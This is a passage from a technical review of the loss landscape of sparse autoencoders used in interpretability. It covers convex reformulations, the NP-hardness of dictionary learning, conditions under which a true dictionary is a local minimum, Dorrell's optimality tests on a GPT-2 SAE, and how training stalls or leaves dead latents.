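A convex problem also needs a convex set of allowed points. Since the codes are non-negative, Q must be a matrix of inner products of non-negative vectors, a property known as complete positivity. Suppose Q₁ comes from the codes Z₁ and Q₂ from the codes Z₂. An SAE that has the latents of both, with every activity divided by √2, gives the midpoint of Q₁ and Q₂. This SAE has twice as many latents, so the midpoint is allowed if the number of latents can double.

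The limit on the number of latents is therefore the only part of the problem that is still not convex. With one latent, an SAE can produce the matrix with diagonal (1, 0) and zeros elsewhere by responding to the first of two inputs, or the matrix with diagonal (0, 1) and zeros elsewhere by responding to the second, but it needs two latents to produce the midpoint of these matrices.

The limit on the number of latents stops mattering once there are N(N+1)/2 of them. A symmetric N × N matrix has that many independent entries, and each latent adds one matrix to Q. By Carathéodory's theorem, a sum of any number of such matrices can be rewritten, after rescaling, as a sum of at most N(N+1)/2 of them. This bound is about 5 × 10¹¹ latents for a million inputs and about 3 × 10¹⁹ for the 8 billion activation vectors of Bricken and colleagues. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained has 16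 million latents, which would meet the bound for fewer than 6,000 inputs.

Lifting is consistent with the connectedness argument because it maps in the opposite direction. A change of variables computes the weights from the new coordinates, whereas lifting computes Q from the codes and merges all the copies into one point. Recovering the latents then requires factorising Q, which may have several solutions. Dorrell and colleagues give sufficient conditions for there to be only one, which amount to the latents having different enough patterns of activity.

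Dorrell notes that the reformulation also holds when a ReLU encoder computes the codes. The latents of two SAEs can still be pooled, and ReLU still allows each latent to be rescaled. The pooling step fails for TopK because adding new latents can switch off existing ones.

### The price of convexity

A convex problem can still be hard to solve. Dorrell points out that deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, so an algorithm could not efficiently check whether a proposed Q is allowed. Dorrell and colleagues say this is why their work contains theorems about optimal codes but no practical convex solver. Q's size is another difficulty, since a million inputs give it 10¹² entries.

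The solution is a greater problem for interpretability. When there are spare latents, replacing two latents that point in different directions with a single one aligned with the input lowers the L1 penalty. Repeating this for every input leads to a global minimum with one decoder row per data point. Each row points from the bias b towards its input, and each code has at most one active latent.

Adding a third input, (0.71, 0.71), to the running example is enough to show the effect. With two latents along the axes, reconstructing the new input exactly takes a code with an L1 norm of about 1.41. A third latent along the diagonal reduces this to 1. This lowers the loss, but it replaces the description that a researcher would probably prefer, in which the new input is a mixture of two existing parts.

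Real data may need fewer rows than there are inputs. Dorrell shows that inputs on the same ray from b can share a latent, and that inputs within λ/2 of b need no latent. For small λ, the best b is the geometric median of the inputs, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. Dorrell tested this with a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, and only four latents became active, one for each arm. Activation vectors in a language model have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and are unlikely to fall on shared rays like this.

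With free codes, the convex limit of dictionary learning is close to a lookup table. A ReLU encoder weakens this conclusion, because a latent can be active on just one input only if a hyperplane separates that input from all the others. The convex limit avoids bad local minima by removing the restriction on the number of latents, which is what forces inputs to share directions.

### A test for global optimality

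The lifted problem also gives a test for whether adding a latent to a smaller dictionary would lower the loss. Suppose a solution reconstructs some input with a residual (the part of the input it misses) of length ρ. Adding a latent that points along this residual and has a small activity s on that input changes the squared error from ρ² to (ρ − s)², a reduction of about 2ρs. It also adds λs to the penalty, so the loss falls if ρ is greater than λ/2. A latent shared by several inputs cannot lower the loss more per unit of activity than one that points along the largest residual.

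This gives Dorrell's test, by which a solution is globally optimal, even among dictionaries of unlimited size, if its existing latents are at a local optimum and no residual is longer than λ/2. (Dorrell's threshold is λ, because he writes the penalty as 2λ times the L1 norm.) Any change to Q amounts to adding new latents and adjusting existing ones. If neither lowers the loss to first order, no other Q has a lower loss, because the loss is convex in Q. The running example just passes, since its residuals have length exactly λ/2. If one of its two latents is dead and the other handles (1,0), the residual on (0,1) has length 1, and the solution fails the test for any λ below 2.

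Trained SAEs are probably far from passing this test. Dorrell reports figures for an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on the 768-dimensional activations of the language model GPT-2 small. With its training settings, the threshold is about 3 per cent of an activation vector's distance from the mean. The SAE leaves 14 per cent of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to residuals of about 37 per cent of that distance, or about twelve times the threshold. A wider dictionary with free codes could therefore reach a lower loss. Failing the test shows only that more latents would help, not whether this SAE is the best of its own size.

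### Earlier convex versions

Bach and colleagues had found the wide convex limit by another route in 2008. They optimize over the matrix of reconstructions and assign each matrix the smallest penalty with which a dictionary of any size can produce it. They prove that this smallest penalty is a convex function of the matrix, again by pooling two dictionaries into one. If the codes have an L1 penalty and the decoder rows have fixed length, the smallest penalty is the sum of the lengths of the reconstructed vectors. The best reconstruction then shortens every input by a fixed amount, setting inputs shorter than that amount to zero, and the dictionary consists of copies of the data.

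To avoid this trivial answer, they added an L2 term to the penalty on the activities, which favours smaller dictionaries. They knew of no efficient way to compute the resulting convex function, so they minimised a convex lower bound to it and used the solution to start a non-convex search, a step they call rounding. They compared three methods on synthetic data by measuring how well each recovered vectors from noisy copies. The table shows some of their results for 200 vectors, as the percentage by which each method reduced the error relative to denoising with a singular value decomposition, which doesn't use sparsity. Negative values mean a larger error.

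| Active atoms per vector | Dimensions | Atoms | Non-convex | Convex, then rounded | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 45.5 | 16.4 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 7.6 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 10 | 20 | −9.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The ordinary non-convex method did much better than the convex one when the codes were very sparse and the dictionary was small. It did worse when the dictionary was large relative to the dimension, and it substantially harmed the results when the codes were dense. SAEs combine sparse codes with large dictionaries, so they do not clearly match any of these cases, and experiments with 200 vectors in at most 20 dimensions are weak evidence about training on billions of activation vectors. Still, the experiments show that the solution to a convex objective can be less useful than the local minima of a non-convex one.

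Bach and colleagues also warn that a problem that is convex in the matrix of reconstructions may still have several local minima when written in terms of a dictionary and codes, however wide the dictionary. Gradient training can get stuck at one of these, because the dictionary and codes that give a slightly better reconstruction can be too far from the current ones for small steps in the weights to find. They prove an exception for smooth losses that are convex in UUᵀ, where each row of U is the code for one input. For these losses, any local minimum at which the columns of U are linearly dependent is global. The proof requires rotating the codes freely, which non-negative codes do not allow. A dead latent in an SAE, which makes a column of U zero, is therefore not evidence that training has found the global minimum.

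*Convex Neural Networks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2005) applied the idea even earlier, to neural networks with one hidden layer. It treats the network as if it contained every possible hidden unit, with an L1 penalty on the output weights to keep most of them at zero. Training only the output weights is a convex problem, and an infinite set of candidate units has no numbering to permute. The algorithm adds one unit at a time, choosing the one that would reduce the loss most, much as Dorrell's test checks for a residual that would justify a new latent. Finding the best unit to add is itself a hard problem. Pilanci and Ergen later worked on convex forms of wide one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with L2 regularisation, and Dorrell and colleagues relate that work to their own result that such networks are convex in Q.

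### Computational hardness

Each of these convex versions is hard to compute, trivial, or only a bound on the original problem. Complexity theory suggests that the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Tillmann (2014) proves in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* that it is NP-hard to find a dictionary that represents a set of training vectors exactly with as few non-zero activities as possible, even when the dictionary has only as many atoms as the vectors have dimensions.

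Tillmann remarks that the known hardness of finding the sparsest code for a given dictionary does not prove that dictionary learning is hard, because a problem can be easy even if the usual algorithm for it includes hard steps. He shows that dictionary learning is NP-hard even when the dictionary is square. If a square dictionary is invertible, each vector has only one code, so coding is easy and the hardness must come from choosing the dictionary. The proof translates each instance of another NP-hard problem into dictionary learning. That problem is to multiply a given matrix by an invertible one so that the product has as few non-zero entries as possible.

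Even an approximate answer is hard to find in the worst case. Tillmann shows that, unless every problem in NP has a nearly polynomial algorithm, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a number of non-zero activities within a factor of 2 to the power (log m)^(1−ε) of the optimum, for any ε > 0, where m is the dimension of the vectors. This factor grows faster than any power of log m. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but complexity theorists widely believe it too. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, separately prove NP-hardness, starting from a problem about cutting graphs. Their algorithms are guaranteed to reach stationary points, but not global minima.

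Tillmann also shows that the problem is easy when there are as many atoms as training vectors. The dictionary can then be a copy of the data, with each vector represented by a single atom. This is the same lookup table that appears in the wide convex limit, and it is no longer an informative solution.

Hardness is a separate obstacle from the connectedness argument, because it does not depend on whether the reordered copies are isolated and also applies to formulations that ignore the numbering. If an efficient procedure could turn every instance of Tillmann's problem into an efficiently solvable convex problem, then P would equal NP. However, the theorem is a worst-case result over datasets, and it concerns L0 and exact reconstruction, so it does not directly cover an SAE with an L1 penalty.

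Dictionary learning can be much easier when the data really do come from a sparse dictionary. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, list several algorithms that provably recover the dictionary in polynomial time, with high probability, when random sparse codes generate the data and the atoms are not too similar. They prove that, under comparable assumptions, the usual non-convex objective with an L1 penalty has a local minimum close to the dictionary that generated the data, even with noise and some outliers. They do not prove that this minimum is global or that training will reach it, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations satisfy the assumptions.

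## Are the reordered copies the only minima?

Reordered copies of a minimum are harmless, but minima with different decoder rows are a problem, because two runs that reach them decompose the activations into different directions. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, call minima that differ only in order and sign "benign" and ask whether dictionary learning has any other minima.

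A small change to the running example produces minima that are not reordered copies of each other. Suppose the inputs are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), all equally frequent, and the SAE still has only two latents. For small λ, the loss is lowest when two of the inputs get a latent each and the third is reconstructed as zero. Any of the three inputs can be the omitted one, so there are three dictionaries with equal loss, each in two orders. Two runs that omit different inputs share only one direction.

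If (0,0,1) is rarer than the other two inputs, the best dictionary omits it, but the other two dictionaries are still local minima. One of these omits (0,1,0). The L1 penalty keeps an activity at zero until the inner product of the row and the input exceeds λ/2, so tilting the latent for (0,0,1) slightly towards (0,1,0) doesn't improve the reconstruction of (0,1,0), and it makes the reconstruction of (0,0,1) worse. A TopK SAE with k = 1 has no such threshold, so even a slight tilt of both rows of the latent lowers the loss, and this solution is not a local minimum. Whether a loss has bad minima therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the data.

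### When the true dictionary is a minimum

Most of the theory assumes that a known dictionary generated the data and asks whether minimising the loss would recover it. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) studies a simple version. Each activation vector is a mixture α₁d₁ + … + α_Kd_K of K unknown directions of length one, with no noise. The learner looks for K such directions that reproduce every vector exactly with the smallest mean L1 norm of the activities. There is no encoder. K equals the dimension d and the directions are linearly independent, so each vector has only one code in any candidate dictionary. Each activity α_k is non-zero with probability p, independently of the others, and the non-zero values are Gaussian.

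With two directions, a short calculation shows when the true dictionary is a local minimum. Let μ be the inner product of d₁ and d₂, and tilt d₁ towards d₂ by a small amount ε (away from d₂ if ε is negative). To keep every reconstruction exact, the activity α₁ must become (1 + εμ)α₁ and the activity α₂ must become α₂ − εα₁, to first order. The change in α₁ alters the mean L1 norm by εμ times the mean of |α₁|. The change in α₂ has no effect on average where latent 2 is active, because the two activities have independent signs. But on the fraction 1 − p of inputs where latent 2 is off, its activity goes from zero to −εα₁, which adds |ε||α₁| whichever way d₁ tilts. The total change is

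(εμ + |ε|(1 − p)) × the mean of |α₁|,

and this is positive for both signs of ε exactly when |μ| < 1 − p.

The zeros in the code therefore make the true dictionary a local minimum, and directions that lie close together need sparser codes. If two directions have an inner product of 0.7, each must be active on fewer than 30 per cent of inputs. Gribonval and Schnass found the same rule by simulation in two dimensions, with a hundred random draws for each setting. For K directions, they prove that the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability if two conditions hold. First, the number of training vectors must be at least of the order of K log K. Second, if each direction is active on a fraction p of inputs, the square root of the sum of its squared inner products with the other directions must be below 1 − p, with some margin for the finite sample.

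Gribonval and Schnass's condition on the inner products is stricter than necessary because it counts all K directions, although only a few are active at once. Wu and Yu found a sufficient condition that is also almost necessary, since the true dictionary is not a local minimum if the inequality is reversed. Suppose there are 1,000 directions, every pair has the same inner product, and each direction is active on 1 per cent of inputs. Gribonval and Schnass's condition allows an inner product of up to about 0.03, whereas a simple bound derived by Wu and Yu allows about 0.30. In general, Wu and Yu's result allows of the order of 1/μ² active latents per input, where μ is the largest inner product between two directions. They tested their result with ten directions and batches of 2,000 vectors by starting an alternating algorithm at the true dictionary and measuring how far it moved away. The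 boundary between the cases where it stayed and those where it moved away agreed well with the theory.

Both papers assume that activities can be positive or negative, but an SAE with ReLU has only non-negative activities. Wang and colleagues extend the result to data with non-negative activities, which makes the condition easier to meet. In the calculation above, the term −εα₁ no longer averages to zero where latent 2 is active, and the condition becomes 2p − 1 < μ < 1. Any two directions at an angle of 90 degrees or less satisfy it if each is active on less than half of the inputs. However, the learned codes in their problem can still be negative, unlike those of an SAE with ReLU.

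### When there are no others

A local minimum at the true dictionary is of little use if training can stop at many worse ones. Gribonval and Schnass hoped to show that the true dictionary is the only local minimum, up to order and sign, but they had only experimental evidence. For 1,000 vectors in two dimensions, they plotted the loss against the angles of both directions, restricting the angles to half a turn, which removes the sign flips. The loss had two local minima, at the true dictionary and its reordered copy, even though the codes were fairly dense (p = 0.7).

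Wang and colleagues found a counter-example, also in two dimensions. The true directions are the axes, and each is active with probability 0.67. When both are active, their values are usually nearly equal in size, so those inputs lie close to one of the two diagonals. The activities are uncorrelated but not independent. The true directions give a mean L1 norm of about 10.74, and rotating both by 45 degrees lowers it to about 10.59. The rotated dictionary has a lower L1 norm on inputs near the diagonals, which outweighs its higher norm on inputs where only one true direction is active. The true dictionary is still a local minimum, but not the global one.

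The loss has a sharp minimum at the true dictionary and a smooth one after the 45-degree turn. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from it, as |u| does around zero and u² does not. The loss has this kind of kink at the true dictionary because each latent is off on a third of the inputs, and any small turn makes it slightly active on many of them. After the 45-degree turn, a latent is off only when both true directions are off, so there is no kink.

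Wang and colleagues prove that this difference is general. If the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum, it is the only sharp one, up to order and sign. Other local minima may exist, and may even have lower loss. The theorem assumes a square dictionary, no noise and unlimited data. It also assumes that active latents almost never cancel exactly, which holds when their values come from a continuous distribution. For finite samples, they prove a weaker version that rules out only other minima above a fixed level of sharpness. They suggest using sharpness to choose between the results of several runs, and give a test for sharpness based on small perturbations. The theorem does not cover SAEs, although the idea is attractive for them.

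*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) obtains a stronger result by looking for one direction at a time. The unknown is a single unit vector q, and the loss is a smoothed version of the mean of |q · x| over suitably rescaled data. For the three inputs along the axes, the loss without smoothing is (|q₁| + |q₂| + |q₃|)/3, which is ⅓ when q lies along an axis and 0.47 halfway between two axes, at (0.71, 0.71, 0). Moving q from this halfway point towards either of those two axes lowers the loss, and moving it towards the third raises it, so the point is a saddle. The only local minima are the three axis directions and their opposites.

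They prove the same for random data. If each activity is non-zero less than half the time, then with high probability the loss in n dimensions has exactly 2n local minima, one for each true direction and sign. In the coordinates they use for the proof, the loss curves downwards along some direction at every saddle. The second part, *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (2015), describes how an algorithm can use this curvature to leave the saddles.

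The number of samples the proof requires grows at least as fast as n⁹. For n = 512, that is about 2 × 10²⁴ samples, ignoring constants, whereas Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion vectors of that dimension. Far fewer samples may be enough, but the proof doesn't directly guarantee the result at the scale of SAE training.

Searching for one direction also avoids numbering the latents, so there are 2n minima instead of 2ⁿn!. *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ4-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019) describes a method that finds all the directions of an orthogonal dictionary together, so it has all the reordered copies. The paper argues that the symmetry helps the search, because every copy is an acceptable answer and the algorithm converges quickly to one of them. Zhang, Qu and Wright's survey, *From Symmetry to Geometry* (2020), groups dictionary learning with other non-convex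 problems that have discrete symmetries, and separates these from problems with rotational symmetry, where the equivalent solutions form a continuous set.

### What changes for sparse autoencoders

These theorems show that non-convexity and a huge number of reordered copies need not prevent recovery. But SAEs trained on language models violate most of the theorems' assumptions. The GPT-2 SAE that Dorrell examined has 32 times as many latents as a square dictionary would. It leaves part of every activation vector unexplained, whereas the theorems above on local minima assume exact reconstruction. And concepts in language are not independent, since some are special cases of others.

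The calculation above had to consider only small tilts because the directions in a square dictionary determine each vector's code. In a dictionary with more latents, the same vector has many possible codes, and changes in several latents' activity can offset a change in another's. Gribonval and Schnass prove that their condition is still necessary in this case, but they don't prove that it is sufficient.

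The results for larger dictionaries are about single minima and don't rule out others. Wu and Yu report that Geng and colleagues proved exact local recovery without noise when the number of active latents is at most on the order of 1/μ, and conjecture that the true limit is 1/μ², as it is for square dictionaries. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach's result, which allows noise and outliers, is also local.

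The bound of 1/μ is also hard to meet when there are many more vectors than dimensions. By the Welch bound, any set of 24,576 unit vectors in 768 dimensions includes a pair whose inner product is at least 0.036 in absolute value, so 1/μ can be at most about 28. A single pair of decoder rows with an inner product of 0.5 would reduce it to 2. The theory therefore doesn't rule out minima with different directions, and the example with three inputs and two latents shows that an SAE's loss can have them.

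### A path through a spare latent

Splitting a latent into a spare one connects some reordered copies at constant loss, and a longer sequence of such splits connects all of them. If we add a third latent that is never active to the running example, and keep the L1 penalty and decoder rows of length one, the following steps swap latents 1 and 2 without changing the loss at any point.

Latent 3 is inactive, so its decoder row can rotate to (1,0), the direction of latent 1, without changing the loss. Activity can then shift from latent 1 to latent 3 through a proportional split, which leaves the error and the L1 norm unchanged, until latent 3 has all of it and latent 1 is inactive. Latent 1 can then rotate to (0,1) and receive latent 2's activity in the same way, after which latent 2 can rotate to (1,0) and receive latent 3's.

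| Stage | Active on (1,0) | Active on (0,1) | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
| After the first transfer | Latent 3 | Latent 2 | Latent 1 |
| After the second transfer | Latent 3 | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
| After the third transfer | Latent 2 | Latent 1 | Latent 3 |

Any reordering is a sequence of swaps, so one idle latent is enough to connect all the orderings of an SAE of any size. These paths connect only copies of the same solution and do not lead to solutions with different directions, such as the ones that omit different inputs in the three-input example.

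During each transfer, two latents are active on an input that previously needed one, so an L0 penalty puts a barrier on the path. In the running example, the average L0 rises from 1 to 1.5 as soon as a transfer begins and stays there until it ends, which raises the loss by half the penalty weight. A tight TopK also blocks the gradual transfer, because it drops one of the two shares.

When k = 1, we can avoid this by growing the idle latent to full strength before shrinking the old one. TopK keeps only the larger of the two, and since they have the same decoder row, the reconstruction is exact throughout. This can fail for larger k. Suppose k = 2 and the input is (1, 0.4), so that latents 1 and 2 have activities of 1 and 0.4. When the growing copy of latent 1 passes 0.4, it displaces latent 2, so the SAE loses the second component of the input and the squared error is at least 0.16.

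Simsek and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for neural networks without a sparsity penalty, in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021). They assume that a network of minimal width reaches zero loss only at isolated points, which are permutations of one another. Adding one neuron to each layer then joins all these points into a single connected set. But the wider network also inherits saddles and other critical points (where the gradient is zero) from narrower ones. These inherited points form more families than the global minima do when there are only a few extra neurons, and fewer when there are very many.

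### A test for local minima

Theorems about data from a known dictionary can't be applied to a language model, whose true dictionary (if it has one) is unknown. Dorrell instead derives a condition that every local minimum of dictionary learning must satisfy, whatever the data. Dorrell adapts it from Gribonval and Schnass's condition to cover non-negative codes and dictionaries of any size.

The two-latent case follows from shifting some activity from one latent to the other. Suppose one latent responds to dogs and the other to labradors, and let c be the cosine between their decoder rows. If the labrador row tilts towards the dog row by a small amount ε, the labrador latent supplies a little of the dog direction, so the dog latent's activity can fall by ε times the labrador latent's activity. If m is the labrador latent's mean activity, this lowers the mean L1 norm by εm. To keep the reconstruction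 unchanged, the labrador latent's activity must be multiplied by 1 + εc, which adds εcm. The net reduction is ε(1 − c)m.

The obstacle is that activities can't be negative. On an input where the labrador latent is active and the dog latent is off, the dog latent has nothing to give up. The remedy is to raise the dog latent's activity by a constant on every input and to correct for this in the bias b. If M is the highest activity that the labrador latent reaches while the dog latent is off, the constant has to be εM, and it adds εM to the mean L1 norm. The trade lowers the loss unless

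M/m ≥ 1 − c.

Tilting the other way gives a second limit. The lowest activity of latent 2 while latent 1 is off, divided by m, must be at most 1 − c. Only latents that are never off together can break this limit.

For a whole dictionary, Dorrell combines these limits into one geometric condition. Each input on which a given latent is off defines a point whose coordinates are the other latents' activities, each divided by its mean. The point whose coordinates are 1 minus the given latent's cosine with each of the others must lie inside the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. With only one other latent, the hull is the interval between the two limits.

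If a labrador latent is active only when the dog latent is active, M is zero, and the condition can hold only if c = 1, when the two rows are identical. For any other angle, the trade lowers the loss, and repeating it leads towards a solution in which the dog latent is off on labradors, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. As in the wide convex limit, one latent aligned with the input gives a lower loss than two active together. The dictionary that a person might consider natural, with a general latent and a specific one active together, is therefore not even a local minimum.

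Sparse and independent features easily satisfy the condition, because each varies over its whole range while the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories with orthogonal directions also satisfy it easily, provided some inputs belong to none of them. Dorrell trained dictionaries with two latents on three small datasets at a range of angles, and the latents mixed the features noticeably only where the condition predicted mixing.

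He then tested the GPT-2 SAE, whose training data came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the same collection, 3,700 latents were active more than 0.5 per cent of the time. None of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 per cent gave 77 million pairs, again with no violations. He also found none on English Wikipedia, but he did find some on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code. In one violating pair, a latent that responds to French words in English text was active on so much of French Wikipedia that it was on every time a latent for "as" or "like" was on. When he applied the same SAE to earlier layers of GPT-2, he found 22 violating pairs two layers earlier and 146 four layers earlier.

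Testing pairs can miss violations that involve many latents at once. Dorrell also compared 25 latents with sets of up to 100 others and found no violations on OpenWebText. On code, 2 of the 25 latents failed, even though every pair in the violating sets passed comfortably. The search covered only a small part of the possible sets.

Passing the pairwise test is weak evidence that training reached a minimum because, as Dorrell notes, a single token can decide the result. If a latent is active at a constant strength on 1 per cent of tokens, its activity when on is 100 times its mean, while 1 − c is at most 2. The pair therefore passes if the latent is active at a fiftieth of its usual strength on just one token where the other latent is off. The test does fail on French and code, but the SAE never trained on those data. The violations mean that its dictionary is not optimal for them, which does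 not imply that its training stopped too early.

The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. It covers only small changes that use the existing latents' activity patterns, so it misses, for example, a dead latent that could lower the loss by becoming active. It assumes free codes, too. A ReLU encoder generally can't make the trade above, because it would have to subtract the labrador latent's activity from the dog latent's only where the labrador latent is active. An SAE could therefore be at a minimum of its own loss and still fail the test. Every local minimum of the free-code problem passes, so two dictionaries with quite different directions could both pass on the same data.

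## How does gradient training settle on one solution, and where does it stall?

An SAE's loss can have many minima, and a training run reaches at most one of them. Gradient training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so the result depends on the starting weights as well as the loss.

### The starting weights

Suppose two latents start with the same encoder row, bias and decoder row. Swapping them changes nothing, so the loss has the same gradient for both sets of weights. Each training step then moves both by the same amount, and they stay identical throughout training. In the running example, two identical latents can do no better than a single latent, whose mean squared error is at least ½ whatever its direction. TopK is a partial exception, because when identical latents tie for the last of the k places, it keeps only one of them, and only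 that one receives a gradient.

Random starting weights prevent such ties, and they also determine which latent ends up with which input. In the running example with TopK, k = 1 and no biases, suppose each latent's encoder and decoder rows start as the same unit vector, 30 degrees from the first axis for latent 1 and 60 degrees for latent 2. On (1,0) their activities are 0.87 and 0.5, so the SAE keeps latent 1. On (0,1) it keeps latent 2. Each latent therefore gets gradients from only one input, and its decoder row turns towards that input until the reconstruction is exact. The assignment never changes during training, because latent 1's activity on (1,0) rises from 0.87 to 1 while latent 2's stays at 0.5. Latent 2's activity there stays fixed because the gradients from (0,1) do not affect the first entry of its encoder row.

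If the two latents swap starting rows, they also swap inputs. In general, reordering the starting weights reorders the result in the same way, provided that both runs use the same data in the same order. All latents draw their starting weights from the same distribution, so each of the n! orderings is equally likely. The reordered copies therefore don't obstruct training, because the random start determines which one training reaches.

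Other differences between starting points do matter. In the running example, a randomly oriented encoder row has two negative entries a quarter of the time. Without a bias, ReLU then sets the latent's activity to zero on both inputs, so only the other latent can reconstruct them.

### Convex pieces

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse such situations in SAEs and in related networks that predict one layer's activations from another's. Their loss is the reconstruction error alone, without biases or a sparsity penalty. They assume that each activation vector is a non-negative mixture of n unit-length feature directions w₁, …, wₙ, and that each feature is absent from at least a fraction S of inputs.

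If features are rare enough, almost every input that contains any feature contains only one. The loss is then approximately

M₁‖w₁ − ŵ₁‖² + M₂‖w₂ − ŵ₂‖² + … + Mₙ‖wₙ − ŵₙ‖²,

where ŵ₁ is the SAE's reconstruction of the input w₁. The weight M₁ is the probability that feature 1 is the only active one, multiplied by the mean of its squared strength when active. The approximation is off by at most n²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest squared error on any input.

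If each feature is active on exactly a fraction 1 − S of inputs, then an input has n(1 − S) active features on average, and the bound is C times the square of that average. The bound is informative only when inputs contain well under one feature on average. The running example needs no approximation, because each of its inputs is a single feature. But Tang and colleagues test their theory on synthetic data with 1,000 features, each active 1 per cent of the time. Those inputs have ten active features on average, so the bound is 100C, and only about one input in 2,300 has exactly one active feature.

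The approximate loss is useful because it divides into convex pieces. With the encoder fixed, the error is convex in the decoder. With the decoder fixed, it is convex in the encoder within any region where the same features activate the same latents, because every activity there is either zero or a linear function of the encoder weights. The earlier example (1 − max(u,0))² has one weight and two such regions. It equals (1 − u)² for positive u and 1 for negative u. In the running example with ReLU, each entry of the encoder is the activity of one latent on one input, before ReLU. The signs of the four entries divide the encoder weights into 16 regions. With an L1 penalty, the two global minima lie in different regions.

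Tang and colleagues use this structure to define their notion of a bad solution, the partial minimum, where the encoder is optimal for the decoder, within its region, and the decoder is optimal for the encoder. This condition is weak because changing both at once may still lower the loss. For example, the saddle of (1 − uv)² at the origin is a partial minimum because changing either variable alone leaves the loss unchanged.

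The paper's main theorem concerns patterns in which every feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several features. According to the theorem, every such pattern that some encoder can produce has a partial minimum with positive loss. Ten orthogonal features can be grouped in 115,974 ways with at least two sharing a latent, so bad partial minima would be extremely common.

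As stated, the theorem is too strong. The proof shows that the loss is flat when an encoder row changes length, but not when it changes direction. Suppose one latent responds to two orthogonal features, with activities a and b, and its decoder row has components p and q along them. The best decoder row for these activities satisfies p/q = M₁a/(M₂b), and the best activities for this decoder row satisfy a/b = p/q. Both hold only if M₁ = M₂. Otherwise the shared latent drifts towards the feature with the larger M, and the pattern has no partial minimum. If M₁ is twice M₂, for example, each round of optimising the decoder and then the encoder doubles a/b, so after ten rounds from an equal start the latent responds about a thousand times as strongly to the first feature as to the second.

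The conclusion does hold for linearly independent features that all have positive inner products with one another. A shared latent can then settle along the direction that best fits the whole group, whatever the weights. Related concepts probably overlap this way, so the theorem is more plausible for a latent that responds to several dog breeds than for one that responds to unrelated features.

### One latent for two features

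Tang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the two inputs of the running example and a TopK SAE with k = 1 and no penalty. Latent 1 has the encoder row (1,1) and the decoder row (½,½), and all weights of latent 2 are zero. Both inputs activate latent 1 at strength 1, and the SAE reconstructs both as (½,½), with a mean squared error of ½. Because the two features have equal weight, these weights are a partial minimum.

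Whether training can stop there depends on the nonlinearity. Suppose first that σ is ReLU, and give latent 2 the small row (ε, −ε) for both its encoder and its decoder. It becomes active on (1,0) at strength ε, which changes the reconstruction to (½ + ε², ½ − ε²), and it stays off on (0,1). The mean error becomes

½ − ε² + ε⁴,

which is below ½ for small ε. With ε = 0.1 it is 0.4901. If the decoder row has the opposite sign, the error rises to ½ + ε² + ε⁴. The point is therefore a saddle. The gradient is zero exactly at the point, but a random disturbance in a suitable direction grows, and training on small random batches supplies such disturbances all the time. In an SAE with decoder rows of length one, escape is easier still. If latent 2's decoder row is (0.71, −0.71), even a small activity on (1,0) lowers the error to first order.

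If latent 2's encoder row is instead (−0.1, −0.1), a small change to the weights no longer activates it. One latent alone cannot bring the mean error below ½, so these weights are a local minimum, even with ReLU.

With TopK and k = 1, it is also a local minimum. The SAE keeps only the most active latent, so latent 2 has no effect on the reconstruction until its activity exceeds latent 1's activity of 1. The minimum depends on the two inputs being equally frequent. If (1,0) is more common, latent 1 drifts towards it and becomes less active on (0,1). Once that activity is small enough, latent 2 needs only a slight positive response to (0,1) to replace latent 1 there and start learning.

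Tang and colleagues write that gradient descent can become trapped at every pattern their theorem covers. The example supports only the weaker claim that training can stall when a latent is firmly off or when TopK discards it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not guarantee where gradient methods converge.

Their benchmark does not clearly support the stronger statement either. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and each SAE has 16,000 latents. A feature counts as recovered if some encoder row has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. A plain TopK SAE recovered 85 per cent of the features, and in a separate test with k = 32 it recovered all of them. A ReLU SAE recovered none, with an average best similarity of 0.205, when 16,000 random directions would reach about 0.15. If two-latent traps were the main difficulty, TopK should do worse than ReLU, because it turns the saddle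 into a local minimum. The ReLU result is so close to chance that a poor choice of penalty or other training settings may well explain it.

### Dead latents

A latent learns only from inputs on which it is active. The gradient of the error with respect to its decoder row is proportional to its activity, and the gradient for its encoder row is zero wherever σ returns zero. A dead latent's weights therefore stay fixed unless changes to other weights reactivate it.

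Many latents are dead before training begins, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found. They trained TopK SAEs of the same size and design on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, while more than 70 per cent died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The explanation starts from the mean activation vector μ. A latent's value before the nonlinearity is

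e · x = e · μ + e · (x − μ),

where e is its encoder row. The first part is the same for every input. If it is negative and large enough, no input can make the latent active. If it is positive but smaller than for other latents, the latent never reaches the top k.

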